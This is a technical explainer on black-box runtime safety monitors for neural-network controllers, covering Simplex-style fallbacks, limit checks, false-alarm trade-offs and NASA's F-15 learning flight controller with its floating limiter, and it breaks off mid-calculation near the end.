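# Safety monitors for neural networks that do not look inside the network

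## What a safety monitor watches and why it is tied to its application

A safety monitor is a mechanism, separate from a neural network, that checks signals while the network runs and triggers a safe response when they break a limit. Engineers add monitors to networks that control physical things, such as cars, aircraft and industrial plants, because they cannot show in advance that the network will behave well in every situation. A neural network computes its output using thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The rule the network follows is not written in its code, and mathematical proofs about its behaviour take a lot of computation even for small networks. Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, reports that proving some properties of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network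 for aircraft, takes more than 100 hours. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still report severe scaling problems for the large models now entering vehicles and robots.

A black-box monitor uses only the network's inputs and outputs and the state of the controlled system, not the network's weights or internal activations. It needs no model of the network, but engineers have to derive the limits it uses from the aircraft, car or plant it protects.

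### The parts

The monitored network takes an input, such as a camera image, and produces an output, such as a steering command. The monitor checks the input, the output and the state of the system (its speed, position, temperature and so on) against the limits. While every value is within its limits, a switch passes the network's command to the motors or control surfaces. If any value breaks a limit, the switch selects the fallback instead, which is either a simpler, trusted controller or a fixed action such as braking to a halt. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, because trusted monitors and a fallback limit the behaviour of a function that nobody can fully verify.

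Written as a function, with *x* for the network's input, *y* for its output and *s* for the state of the system, the monitor is

*m*(*x*, *y*, *s*) = accept, if every limit holds; reject, otherwise.

The machine receives *y* if the monitor accepts it, and otherwise receives *b*(*s*), the command that the fallback *b* computes from the state *s*. Some checks compare successive values, so a practical monitor also stores the last few readings. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a switch that takes control back from the fallback once the system is safe and stable again.

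Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must together meet a higher standard of assurance than the network. They also doubt that a monitor always costs far less to develop than the function it guards, as industry practice assumes, because a good monitor for a neural network may itself be difficult to engineer.

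### Origins in fault-tolerant computing

This arrangement is older than its use with neural networks. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, dates the unifying concept of fault tolerance, the continued delivery of a service in spite of faults, to 1967. Designers dealt with failing hardware by running several copies of a computer and comparing the results. Copying a program also copies its bugs, so software needed another method. A research effort that Brian Randell started at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1970 produced the recovery block, in which a program runs and an acceptance test checks the result. If the result fails the test, the computer restores its earlier state and runs a different program for the same job.

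In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, Melliar-Smith (1983) illustrates the acceptance test with a program that sorts a list of numbers. The test checks that the finished list is in order and has the same sum as the original. This takes less computation than checking that every original number is still there, but a faulty program that turned the list 3, 1 into 2, 2 would pass. The test ignores the checked program's local variables, partly because each alternative program will probably have different ones. A black-box monitor likewise ignores a network's activations.

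Melliar-Smith also calculated what determines the reliability of such a system. It depends heavily on the share of errors the test misses, while adding fallbacks beyond the first barely changes the rate of undetected errors. The calculation assumes that the test and the program fail independently. If both are based on the same mistaken idea of what the system should do, the mistake will pass the test. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks alone could not meet the reliability requirements of flight control. According to the report, engineers could still use them to try improved flight software while keeping a thoroughly validated older version on standby.

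Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to let factories and defence systems install new control software without stopping. It adapts the idea of restoring an earlier state of a computer's memory to physical machines such as aircraft, which cannot return to where they were a second ago. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi place constraints on a controller's inputs, its outputs and the state of the machine, but not on the controller's internal states. They divide the machine's states into operational states, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states, which lie between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from the operational states to the mishap states. For a demonstration, they balanced an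 inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into its control software while it ran.

Simplex also changes what the test checks. An acceptance test checks whether a result is correct, which is often impossible to tell for a steering or throttle command. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, proposes judging a command by the state it would lead to. If that state might be unstable, the system rejects the command; otherwise it executes the command, whether or not it is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747. The aircraft should fly under the normal controller only where the secondary one could keep it stable.

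Designers disagree about how much proof the fallback needs. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school requires extensive verification of the fallback and the monitor, while another assumes nothing about the fallback's safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), takes the second approach and replaces advance proof of the fallback with further checks during operation. In one case study, this scheme provably prevents collisions in groups of F-16s whose neural network controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands. Zheng and colleagues still use Simplex as the run-time layer of their 2026 proposal for systems that contain large models.

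### The basic checks

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a difficulty in monitoring a network that interprets camera images. If the network reports an empty road, nothing on board has the true answer to compare with that report. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error: disagreement with another sensor, conflict with physical knowledge, or inconsistency over time. A few simple checks can detect most of these signs. The first three checks below use the example of a small aircraft whose network commands the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, 50 times a second.

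A range check requires the elevator command to stay between −15 and +15 degrees, so a command of 22 degrees fails. Fenn and colleagues warn that range checks may be necessary but not sufficient, since a command can be well within its range and still be wrong at that moment.

**Rate of change.** The command may change by at most 40 degrees per second, or 0.8 degrees per step. The monitor rejects a jump from 3 to 6 degrees in one step, which is 150 degrees per second, even though both values pass the range check.

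The monitor acts only after a limit has stayed broken for a set persistence time, such as 0.1 seconds or five steps in a row. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) reason that a single wrong output does not lead directly to an accident in a well-designed system, whereas a run of wrong outputs may coincide with some other fault. Waiting delays the monitor's response. If a car's camera network processes ten images a second and the monitor waits for five wrong outputs, a car moving at 30 metres per second covers about 15 metres before the monitor acts. NASA's floating limiter, which guarded a learning flight controller on an F-15, is a check on commands of this kind.

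A monitor can check a network's output against a second sensor. If a camera network estimates that the car ahead is 42 metres away and the radar measures 30, a monitor with a tolerance of 5 metres rejects the estimate, though the comparison alone cannot show which is wrong. Fenn and colleagues describe a variant in which a separate sensor measures the surroundings, such as the light level for a network trained only on clear scenes. They also report an objection from Jha and colleagues, who hold that the network's own sensors will surely be better than the monitor's. This objection matters most when the monitor must resolve fine detail, because a crude sensor can still expose a large error.

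A monitor can check how closely a new input resembles past data. Suppose the training images have a mean brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 20. A new image with a brightness of 45 lies (45 − 120) / 20 = −3.75 standard deviations from the mean. If brightness follows a bell curve, about 99.7 per cent of familiar images fall within three standard deviations, so the monitor treats this one as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Testing each property alone can miss odd combinations. A bright image and a clock reading of midnight are each ordinary, but together they suggest glare or a faulty clock. Cheng and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis distance, a measure that accounts for correlations between properties.

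### Reading the network's interior or ignoring it

Many researchers build monitors that do read the network's inner activations. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training data through a trained image classifier and record the values at a layer near the output, separately for each class. They then draw a box around each cluster of recorded values by setting a lowest and a highest value for every neuron. During operation, the monitor accepts a classification if the new values fall inside a box for the predicted class. In their small example with two neurons, one class has a box from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network predicts that class when the two neurons have values of 0.30 and 0.45, the monitor rejects the prediction.

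Their argument against black-box methods is that some of these monitors reject an output only when the network's confidence score is low, but nothing in ordinary training lowers that score on unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the network assigned a digit a probability of 0.95 or more. A monitor that relied on these scores would have missed these errors, whereas one that checked for unusual activations might have caught them.

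A monitor that looks inside the network is tied to one particular set of weights. Xiang's monitor, tested on adaptive cruise control, splits the network's weights into positive and negative parts and builds two auxiliary networks from them to calculate upper and lower bounds on the system's state. New weights require new auxiliary networks. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple detectors on the activations of two language models, updated the models and ran the old detectors again. After fine-tuning (further training on new examples), between 43 and 54 per cent of the detectors lost at least 0.05 on a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, at most about 3 per cent lost that much. An automatic realignment that required no new labelled examples repaired all 111 damaged cases on which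 Duan tried it. An activation monitor therefore needs maintenance if the model changes a few times a year, and has no fixed reference if the network keeps learning during operation.

Limited access is a stronger reason than computing load to avoid the network's interior. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) needs 15 milliseconds per image and 5.2 megabytes of memory, which a camera system processing ten images a second could handle. But a supplier may keep a network proprietary, and a very large network may have no inner layer whose meaning anyone can state. A black-box monitor works in both cases, and its workings can stay simple enough to inspect. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes run-time assurance as a white-box system around a black-box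 controller, and notes that the controller could equally be a human pilot.

A monitor that does not look inside the network can miss errors that look ordinary from outside. If a familiar-looking image leads to a plausible but wrong position estimate, the estimate passes every range and rate check. The monitor can then react only once the vehicle begins to stray, and only if it measures the vehicle's position independently.

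### Why the limits belong to one application

Avizienis contrasts two ways of catching a faulty program. One is a vote among several programs, which is generic because the same comparison works whatever the programs compute. The other is an acceptance test, which has to fit the particular service. A safety monitor resembles an acceptance test because it also has to fit its application.

Suppose a network commands a steering angle of 5 degrees. For a vehicle with a wheelbase *L* of 2.7 metres travelling at speed *v*, the sideways acceleration is roughly *v*² × tan(5°) / *L*. In a warehouse truck moving at 2 metres per second, this is 0.13 metres per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice. In a car on a motorway at 30 metres per second, the formula gives 29 metres per second squared, or about 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity). Ordinary tyres lose their grip at around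 1 g, so the same command that is routine in the truck would make the car skid.

The monitor's limits also depend on the fallback. Suppose the fallback in both vehicles is a full stop, and the brakes take half a second to act. The monitor must then raise its alarm at a distance from an obstacle of at least *v* × 0.5 + *v*² / (2*a*), where *v* is the vehicle's speed and *a* is its braking deceleration. The truck, braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs 2 metres, while the car, braking at 6, needs 90. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its monitor must leave space for a recovery manoeuvre, and the shape of that space depends on speed, height and the manoeuvre.

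Hazards also differ between applications. Kaakai and Raffi built a black-box monitor for a network that inspects welds on car axles in a Renault plant, where the danger is that a bad weld passes as good. With Renault's staff, they identified brightness and blur as the image properties that most affected the network. They then gradually altered test images to find where its accuracy fell sharply, and set the limits there. Those limits bound the network's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. Another factory could reuse the program but would have to find its own limits. Renault might also have to find new limits after retraining the network, because the existing ones came from one network's measured performance. A black-box monitor's limits don't depend on the network only where physics alone sets them, as in the braking example.

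### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the network is behaving acceptably. A missed detection is a dangerous network error that raises no alarm. Tightening a check's limit reduces missed detections but adds false alarms, and loosening it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better signal.

LNE, a French testing institute, evaluated the weld monitor on 11,000 images and found that it caught between 90 and 100 per cent of the badly blurred, dark or overexposed ones. Between about a fifth and a third of its alarms were false. Kaakai and Raffi accept this rate of false alarms for now because missing a bad weld matters more than raising an unnecessary alarm. LNE counted an alarm as correct when the image was clearly degraded, whether or not the network had misjudged the weld, so the figures measure how well the monitor detects bad images and only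 indirectly how well it detects network errors.

When errors are rare, most alarms are false even with a good monitor. Suppose a network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 images, and its monitor catches 99 per cent of these errors while wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of the good outputs. Over a million images, the monitor catches 990 errors, misses 10 and raises 9,990 false alarms. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every ten seconds. A persistence time reduces false alarms, but by less than multiplying the false-alarm rates for single images would suggest, because fog or low sun that disturbs one image usually disturbs the next.

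False alarms also reduce safety. Hobbs and Li cite evidence that frequent nuisance activations lead people to switch a system off. In a study of an automatic ground-collision system, one pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough for that to happen. The designers of the version that now flies on F-16s ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", and it takes control only after a human pilot would have acted. If the fallback is itself risky, such as hard braking in dense traffic, a false alarm can cause an accident. Researchers working on runway detection measure a monitor's benefit and drawback as "safety gain" and "availability cost".

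Operators can find a monitor's unnecessary rejections much more easily than its wrong acceptances. As Melliar-Smith observed of acceptance tests, engineers can use a log of rejections to find the unnecessary ones. A wrongly accepted result leaves no entry, so a log with few entries may mean that the network is working well or that the monitor is missing the network's errors.

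## A learning flight controller on NASA's F-15

In 2006, two NASA test pilots flew an F-15 fighter whose neural networks kept changing their own weights during flight. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California ran the project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, to test whether such networks could keep a damaged aircraft controllable. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and other pilots and engineers on the project, notes that crews have landed severely damaged aircraft before, but usually because the pilots were very skilled and very lucky.

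Networks that learn in flight are especially hard to verify in advance because their weights soon differ from those engineers tested on the ground. NASA therefore put safety monitors in the aircraft's ordinary flight control computers and kept, as a fallback, its conventional control laws, which turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Melliar-Smith had suggested a similar arrangement in 1983.

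### How the networks learned

The test aircraft was a heavily modified early F-15 with two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. The pilot's stick moved the control surfaces only through computers. The research controller turned each stick movement into a desired motion and used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate the surface positions that would produce it. Where the model was wrong, the aircraft's motion differed from the desired motion, and the networks learned to add a correction.

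Roll, pitch and yaw each had a network, and all three were tiny. The pitch network multiplied seven inputs, such as the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), by seven weights and added up the results:

*u* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇*x*₇

The output *u* was a correction to the commanded pitch acceleration, in degrees per second squared. Every 0.0125 seconds, or 80 times a second, each weight changed by

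Δ*w* = −*G* × (*e* × *x* + *L* × |*e*| × *w*) × 0.0125

Here *e* is the feedback controller's error signal, *G* sets the speed of learning, and the term with *L* pulls the weight back towards zero. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes two further restraints. The engineers capped the size of the weights and stopped learning whenever the error was inside a "dead zone", set at 120 per cent of the errors they had seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft.

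The flight control computers simulated damage for the networks to correct for. They could freeze the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. With one stabilator frozen, a pitch command produces only half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft. The computers could also change how the canards responded to the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

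### One computer and its worst failure

The F-15's flight control system had four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a separate research computer that had no duplicate, an arrangement engineers call single-string. According to *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009), this kept the hardware and software simpler and helped hold down the cost. But it left no second computer to detect or outvote a wrong command.

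NASA had a mathematical proof that the learning rule would keep the tracking error and the weights bounded, but the proof did not cover processor faults. Even a bounded error can be large enough to damage an aircraft. The engineers therefore planned for a hardover, which they considered the worst command the research computer was likely to send. A hardover moves a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. Feedback and the pilot can often correct a small or brief error, but a hardover at high speed can overload the structure before anyone reacts.

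The pilots also required a limit on the jolt when the monitors switched the networks off. The aircraft's acceleration had to stay within 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically of its value in trimmed flight, when the aircraft flies steadily without further correction.

One monitor was a set of fixed limits on the state of the aircraft. The pilot chose between two sets of these limits. The narrower set allowed vertical accelerations from −1 to 2.1 g and roll rates up to 75 degrees per second, while the wider one allowed −2 to 5 g and up to 300 degrees per second. Both kept the aircraft between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between Mach 0.55 and 0.95. If any value left its range, the flight control computers returned to the conventional control laws.

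These limits failed against a simulated hardover. When the engineers inserted a pitch-up command, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. (Larson and colleagues list the wider set's limit as 5 g and do not explain the difference.) In a similar test in roll, the monitor never acted, because the sideways acceleration did not reach its limit. The wider set allowed 1 g sideways, so a hardover could exceed the pilots' 0.5 g without raising an alarm.

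The command causes the acceleration, so by the time the acceleration becomes excessive, the aircraft is already rotating. A lower limit would have triggered the alarm earlier but ruled out the planned tests, in which the pilots had to track another aircraft through a 3 g turn. The engineers therefore needed to detect the wrong command itself.

### The West Virginia design of 2004

*Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004) describes a monitor that researchers at West Virginia University designed for this purpose with NASA's engineers. It supervised three modes of flight. In the nominal mode, the conventional control laws flew the aircraft. The networks were active in the other two modes, on a healthy aircraft in the research mode and while the computers simulated damage in the failure mode. The monitor controlled when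 the pilot could move to a more demanding mode and when the aircraft had to return to a less demanding one.

The researchers sorted abnormal situations into nine categories:

1. failures in the aircraft's own systems, such as its engines or sensors
2. failures reported by the research computer
3. flight outside the permitted speeds and altitudes
4. excessive accelerations, rotation rates or flow angles
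5. an unsuitable configuration, such as low fuel or a badly placed centre of gravity
6. failures of the data link between computers
7. poor tracking of the commanded rotation rates
8. excessive movement of the control surfaces
9. excessive activity in the networks.

Categories 1 to 6 had only a green and a red flag. Categories 7 to 9, which measured how well the controllers were working, also had a yellow one. In the research mode, a yellow flag kept the pilot from starting a simulated failure but left the networks on. In the failure mode, a yellow flag cancelled the simulated damage and returned the aircraft to the research mode. A red flag in either mode brought back the conventional control laws.

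For categories 7 to 9, the monitor calculated its limits from the recent behaviour of each signal. The upper limit was

mean + *b* × standard deviation + bias,

and the lower limit subtracted the same amounts. A smaller *b* gave the yellow limit and a larger one the red limit. A signal had to break its limit a set number of times within a time window before the flag changed. The monitor also widened the limits briefly after a simulated failure began, because a frozen tail surface makes many signals jump even when the networks respond well.

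One simulation involved demanding stick movements. The networks came on at 15, 30 and 50 seconds, and each time the movement of the control surfaces exceeded the limits and the monitor restored the conventional laws. At 60 seconds the networks came on again and stayed on. Ten seconds later the researchers froze a stabilator, and by 75 seconds a yellow flag had cancelled the failure. A red flag soon followed. Napolitano and colleagues concluded that the monitor had performed as expected. However, vigorous flying had set off these alarms without any deliberate fault in the networks, and the same problem recurred in later tests.

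The full design was too complicated to validate easily. For categories 7 and 9, the researchers had considered 36 signals. Eighteen were the tracking error, its mean, its standard deviation and the rate of change of each, for roll, pitch and yaw. The other 18 were the networks' outputs, the sums of their weights and of their weight updates, and the rate of change of each, on the same three axes. After discussions with NASA, the researchers kept only the three tracking errors and the three network outputs.

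Simulations by Napolitano and colleagues showed a drawback of cutting the 36 signals to six, because any of the 36 could be the first to reveal a problem. In one simulated failure, the check on the network's output raised an alarm and the sum of the weights did not; in another, the reverse happened. Napolitano and colleagues argued that abnormal situations would still show up in the remaining six signals. More signals could shorten the time to detection, but so could tighter limits on the six, though tighter limits would also cause more false alarms.

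The automatic monitor became a black-box monitor when the design stopped using the network's weights. Engineers in the control room could still follow the weights on a display during the flights.

### How the floating limiter works

The simplified monitor checks each signal with a floating limiter, a pair of limits that move with the signal but only at a restricted speed. If *s*(*n*) is the signal at step *n* and *t*(*n*) is the time, the upper and lower bounds are

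UB(*n*) = min { *s*(*n*) + Δ, UB(*n* − 1) + *R* × [*t*(*n*) − *t*(*n* − 1)] }

LB(*n*) = max { *s*(*n*) − Δ, LB(*n* − 1) − *R* × [*t*(*n*) − *t*(*n* − 1)] }

Napolitano and colleagues print UB(*n* − 1) in the second line as well, evidently a mistake for LB(*n* − 1). The constant Δ is the distance the signal may move at any speed, and *R* is the drift rate, the fastest rate at which a bound may move outwards.

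When the signal is steady, the bounds lie Δ above and below it. The upper bound keeps pace with a slowly rising signal, but if the signal rises faster than *R*, the bound falls behind and the signal eventually reaches it. The limiter then immediately clamps the signal, passing on the value of the bound instead of the network's command.

A persistence counter starts at the same moment. It returns to zero if the signal moves back inside the bounds, but if the signal stays against the bound for the full persistence time, the flight control computers switch the network off. The wait is less risky than in a monitor without a clamp, because the clamp restrains the command while the counter runs. In NASA's version, the limiter also signals the network to stop learning during clamping. Otherwise the network might keep increasing its weights to overcome an error that the clamp was helping to cause.

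Without the range limit, a slowly growing fault would shift the bounds indefinitely. The limit sets a fixed maximum and minimum for the command. Bomben and colleagues report that a command outside this range disengages the network immediately.

According to the limiter's equations, a rapid oscillation passes freely as long as its full swing is smaller than about Δ. NASA wanted this freedom because a network correcting for damage may need to move the control surfaces as fast as their actuators allow. But Larson and colleagues note that the pilot could pull the stick back no faster than the limiter's drift rate, which they considered a reasonable compromise because it still permitted normal manoeuvres.

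### A pitch hardover, step by step

Larson and colleagues publish constants that let a reader follow a hardover through the limiter. For pitch, Δ is 52 degrees per second squared (assuming their "delta" is the Δ in the equations), the range limit is 300, and the persistence time is 0.10 seconds, or eight steps. If a stabilator has been stuck at its trimmed position for some time, the drift rate is 90 degrees per second cubed, so the upper bound can rise by 90 × 0.0125 = 1.125 degrees per second squared at each step.

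The network's command is zero, so the upper bound is 52. A fault in the research computer then makes the command jump to 250 and stay there.

| Step | Time (s) | Faulty command (deg/s²) | Upper bound (deg/s²) | Command passed on (deg/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 250 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 250 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 250 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 250 | 61.0 | 61.0, then network off |

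If the aircraft followed the command perfectly, the clamped signal would add about 5.7 degrees per second to its pitch rate in the tenth of a second before the network was switched off. The full command would have added 25 degrees per second in that time, and more for as long as it lasted. The persistence time alone would therefore not have given enough protection, and the clamp provides most of the protection during the wait.

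If the faulty command were 400 instead of 250, it would break the range limit and switch the network off immediately. A command that grew by 80 degrees per second squared every second would never catch up with the upper bound, which can rise by 90 in that time, and would reach the range limit only after 3.75 seconds. Long before then, the aircraft would probably have broken one of the fixed limits to which NASA had added the floating limiter. Fixed limits are better suited to a slow fault like this because the aircraft has less momentum when the alarm comes.

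### Accelerations and structural loads

The floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g in the simulated pitch hardover that had reached about 10.5 g under the fixed limits. Steady level flight is 1 g, so the jolt was about 1.3 g, within the pilots' requirement of 2 g. Larson and colleagues report that the limiter also restrained the roll hardover, which the fixed limits had missed.

The engineers had to protect the aircraft's structure as well as the pilots' comfort and safety, because unusual combinations of control surfaces can put a heavy load on one part of the airframe even in gentle flight. They had a computer model that predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft, and they first tried to run it on board as a safety monitor. Bomben and colleagues report that it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. The engineers also came to doubt that the model was accurate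 enough. During the test programme they adjusted its limits after comparing its predictions with measurements. If the model had been running on board, each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting the flight software.

NASA therefore used the loads model on the ground to plan flights, monitor them from the control room and choose the limiter's constants. The limiter restricts the command without calculating any load. Its constants were chosen so that, in simulation, the loads stay below 80 per cent of the design limit load, the greatest load for which the structure is designed in normal service. The remaining 20 per cent allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the networks.

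To test the constants, the engineers simulated demanding manoeuvres, such as rolls and 4 g turns, and inserted a hardover at a different moment in each run. They moved the fault along in steps of half a second, so a manoeuvre lasting 20 seconds required 40 runs. Two of the published examples start from level flight:

| Simulated damage (Larson and colleagues) | Limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Load on forward fuselage, share of design limit |
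|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards altered | off | 11 g | 2.5 g | over 200% |
| Canards altered | on | about 2.5 g | under 0.25 g | well below 80% |
| Stabilator frozen at trim | off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | over 150% |
| Stabilator frozen at trim | on | about 2.5 g | under 0.25 g | well below 80% |

If a simulated hardover pushed any load above 80 per cent, NASA did not fly that test condition unless further analysis showed that the scripted stick movements were partly responsible. The monitor's weak points therefore helped determine which test conditions NASA flew.

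The batch simulations also produced a few false alarms, in which the limiter switched the network off within a few steps of engagement or in the middle of a manoeuvre. The pitch signal was usually the cause, under the most severe simulated damage. Larson and colleagues describe the limiter in these cases as "too efficient". They solved the problem by replacing the scripted stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. This was reasonable, since a pilot would be flying the real aircraft, but the monitor itself was unchanged, so its rate of false alarms depended on how the pilot flew.

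### Different limits for each axis and failure

No single set of drift rates suited the whole flight. When a network first engages on a healthy aircraft, its commands should be very small, so a tight limit can catch a fault early. When damage occurs, the network has to change its commands quickly, and a tight limit would switch it off just when the pilot needs it. Once the aircraft has settled, the network must hold whatever correction the damage requires. Larson and colleagues therefore gave the limiter three sets of drift rates: one for before a failure, one for the three-second transition after it, and one for the rest of the flight.

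| Constant (Larson and colleagues) | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Range limit (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Persistence time (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Drift rate before a failure (deg/s³) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Drift rate, stabilator stuck at trim: transition / afterwards | 150 / 500 | 50 / 90 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Drift rate, stabilator stuck at trim + 4°: transition / afterwards | 430 / 850 | 60 / 60 | 0.03 / 0.09 |
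| Drift rate, canards altered, first set: transition / afterwards | 100 / 100 | 1 / 1 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

The engineers tuned these numbers in the simulator until the accelerations and loads met their requirements. The physics of the aircraft explains much of the pattern. A stuck stabilator makes the aircraft roll when the pilot wants only to pitch, so the roll network must be able to make large corrections. Altered canards mainly reduce stability in pitch, and for the first set of canard failures the pitch limit hardly drifts. Larson and colleagues don't explain this low value, but a less stable aircraft probably reacts more strongly to a wrong pitch command. In the simulations without the limiter, the hardover with altered canards reached 11 g, compared with 8.5 g for the frozen stabilator. The yaw limits are very small because the yaw network's commands were very small.

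The need for this tuning would be a weakness on an aircraft with real damage. Bomben and colleagues stress that the networks needed no information about the nature or extent of a failure, but the limiter's drift rates depended on both. This information was easy to provide in the tests, because the pilot selected the failure from a cockpit menu and the flight control computers created it. After a collision or a missile strike, there would be no menu selection to determine the limiter's constants. A real system would have to identify the damage first or use one compromise setting for every kind of damage.

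The test conditions also made the fallback safer. In the West Virginia design, switching back to the conventional control laws also removed the simulated damage, so those laws took over a healthy aircraft. With a real jammed stabilator, a false alarm would remove the networks' help but not the damage.

### What the monitors did in flight

Bomben and colleagues report that the floating limiter switched the networks off a few times during the 2006 flights when the pilots flew aggressively, but never tripped needlessly when they flew normally. They do not say how many times or when this happened, or name the manoeuvres. Since they mention no fault in the research computer, the disengagements were most likely false alarms, like those that demanding stick movements had already caused in simulation. The programme included aggressive flying, in which the pilots deliberately moved out of position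 behind or beside another aircraft and corrected with increasing force.

NASA prepared for such interruptions. In the formation tests, the pilots flew two aircraft widths from their partner, farther than usual, to leave room for a jolt if the system switched itself off. The team also ruled out stabilator failures larger than 4 degrees from trim, partly because a sudden return to the conventional control laws would have disturbed the aircraft too much. Before the main tests, the pilots switched the system off on purpose during 3 g turns and rolls. Bomben and colleagues describe all the resulting jolts as benign. The measured loads mostly stayed below 70 per cent of the design limit, but a few reached up to 84 per cent on the ailerons, the roll-control surfaces on the wings.

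The flight accounts by Bomben and colleagues, Bosworth, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes do not describe any hardover in the air. The flights therefore tested how often the limiter interfered with normal operation and how smoothly the fallback took over. All the evidence that the limiter would contain a hardover comes from simulation. The simulation's results are more credible because it predicted the aircraft's movements well when Larson and colleagues gave it stick inputs recorded in flight.

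The networks did cause a different kind of trouble in flight. With a frozen stabilator and the networks on, one of the two pilots experienced pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make its swaying worse. In two formation tests he rated the sideways handling at 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. With the same failures and the networks off, he had rated precise formation-keeping at 4 and 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes mention no disengagement in these tests. The floating limiter checks for commands that move too far in one direction, so a moderate oscillation can remain within its bounds.

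After the flights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes examined one of the two cases and traced the oscillation mainly to a single weight in the pitch network, which fed roll commands into pitch. Setting that weight to zero in a model of the aircraft made the roll response look normal again. The West Virginia researchers had considered monitoring the sum of the weights, but this would probably not have given a clear warning. The five most important pitch weights added up to 2.68 in that test, and the troublesome one contributed only 0.33. The networks did not correct the oscillation because the roll errors were small enough to fall inside the dead zone.

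Later flights with altered canards exposed a slower problem. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, found that the networks made the aircraft considerably more stable under severe simulated damage, but their weights did not always settle. When the pilot repeated a test of rapid stick movements, one weight reached its cap, and the controller responded even more strongly to errors. Bosworth warned that this could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate. Such a gradual loss of stability produces no sudden command, so the floating limiter would not detect it until the vibration was large.

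NASA dealt with the oscillation by redesigning the networks. Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that one of the original inputs was closely related to the error signal that drove the learning, so its weight tended to grow in one direction. The link between the research computer and the flight control computers added a delay of four to five steps, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, which made the oscillations worse. The new version left out that input, and in flight tests with frozen control surfaces it performed significantly better than both the original networks and the controller with no networks.

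## Neural networks flying jets under envelope and collision monitors

The floating limiter on NASA's F-15 checked how fast a command was changing, so it would not have stopped a network that steered gently towards a mountain. Later monitors for jets follow Sha's proposal and check where a command would take the aircraft. They predict the flight path with a mathematical model of the aircraft and compare it with the ground, an airspace boundary or another aircraft's position. The best-known of these monitors protects aircraft flown by human pilots rather than by a network.

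### When to pull up

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set contains only the states from which the controls can keep the vehicle from ever breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, because it has not hit the wall, but it has left the safe set. A monitor has to act before the vehicle leaves the safe set.

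Suppose a jet is descending at 100 metres per second, and its recovery manoeuvre produces a net upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. That is roughly what a 5 g pull leaves after gravity has taken 1 g. The formula for a car's stopping distance also gives the height at which the monitor must trigger the recovery. If the recovery takes half a second to begin, that height is at least

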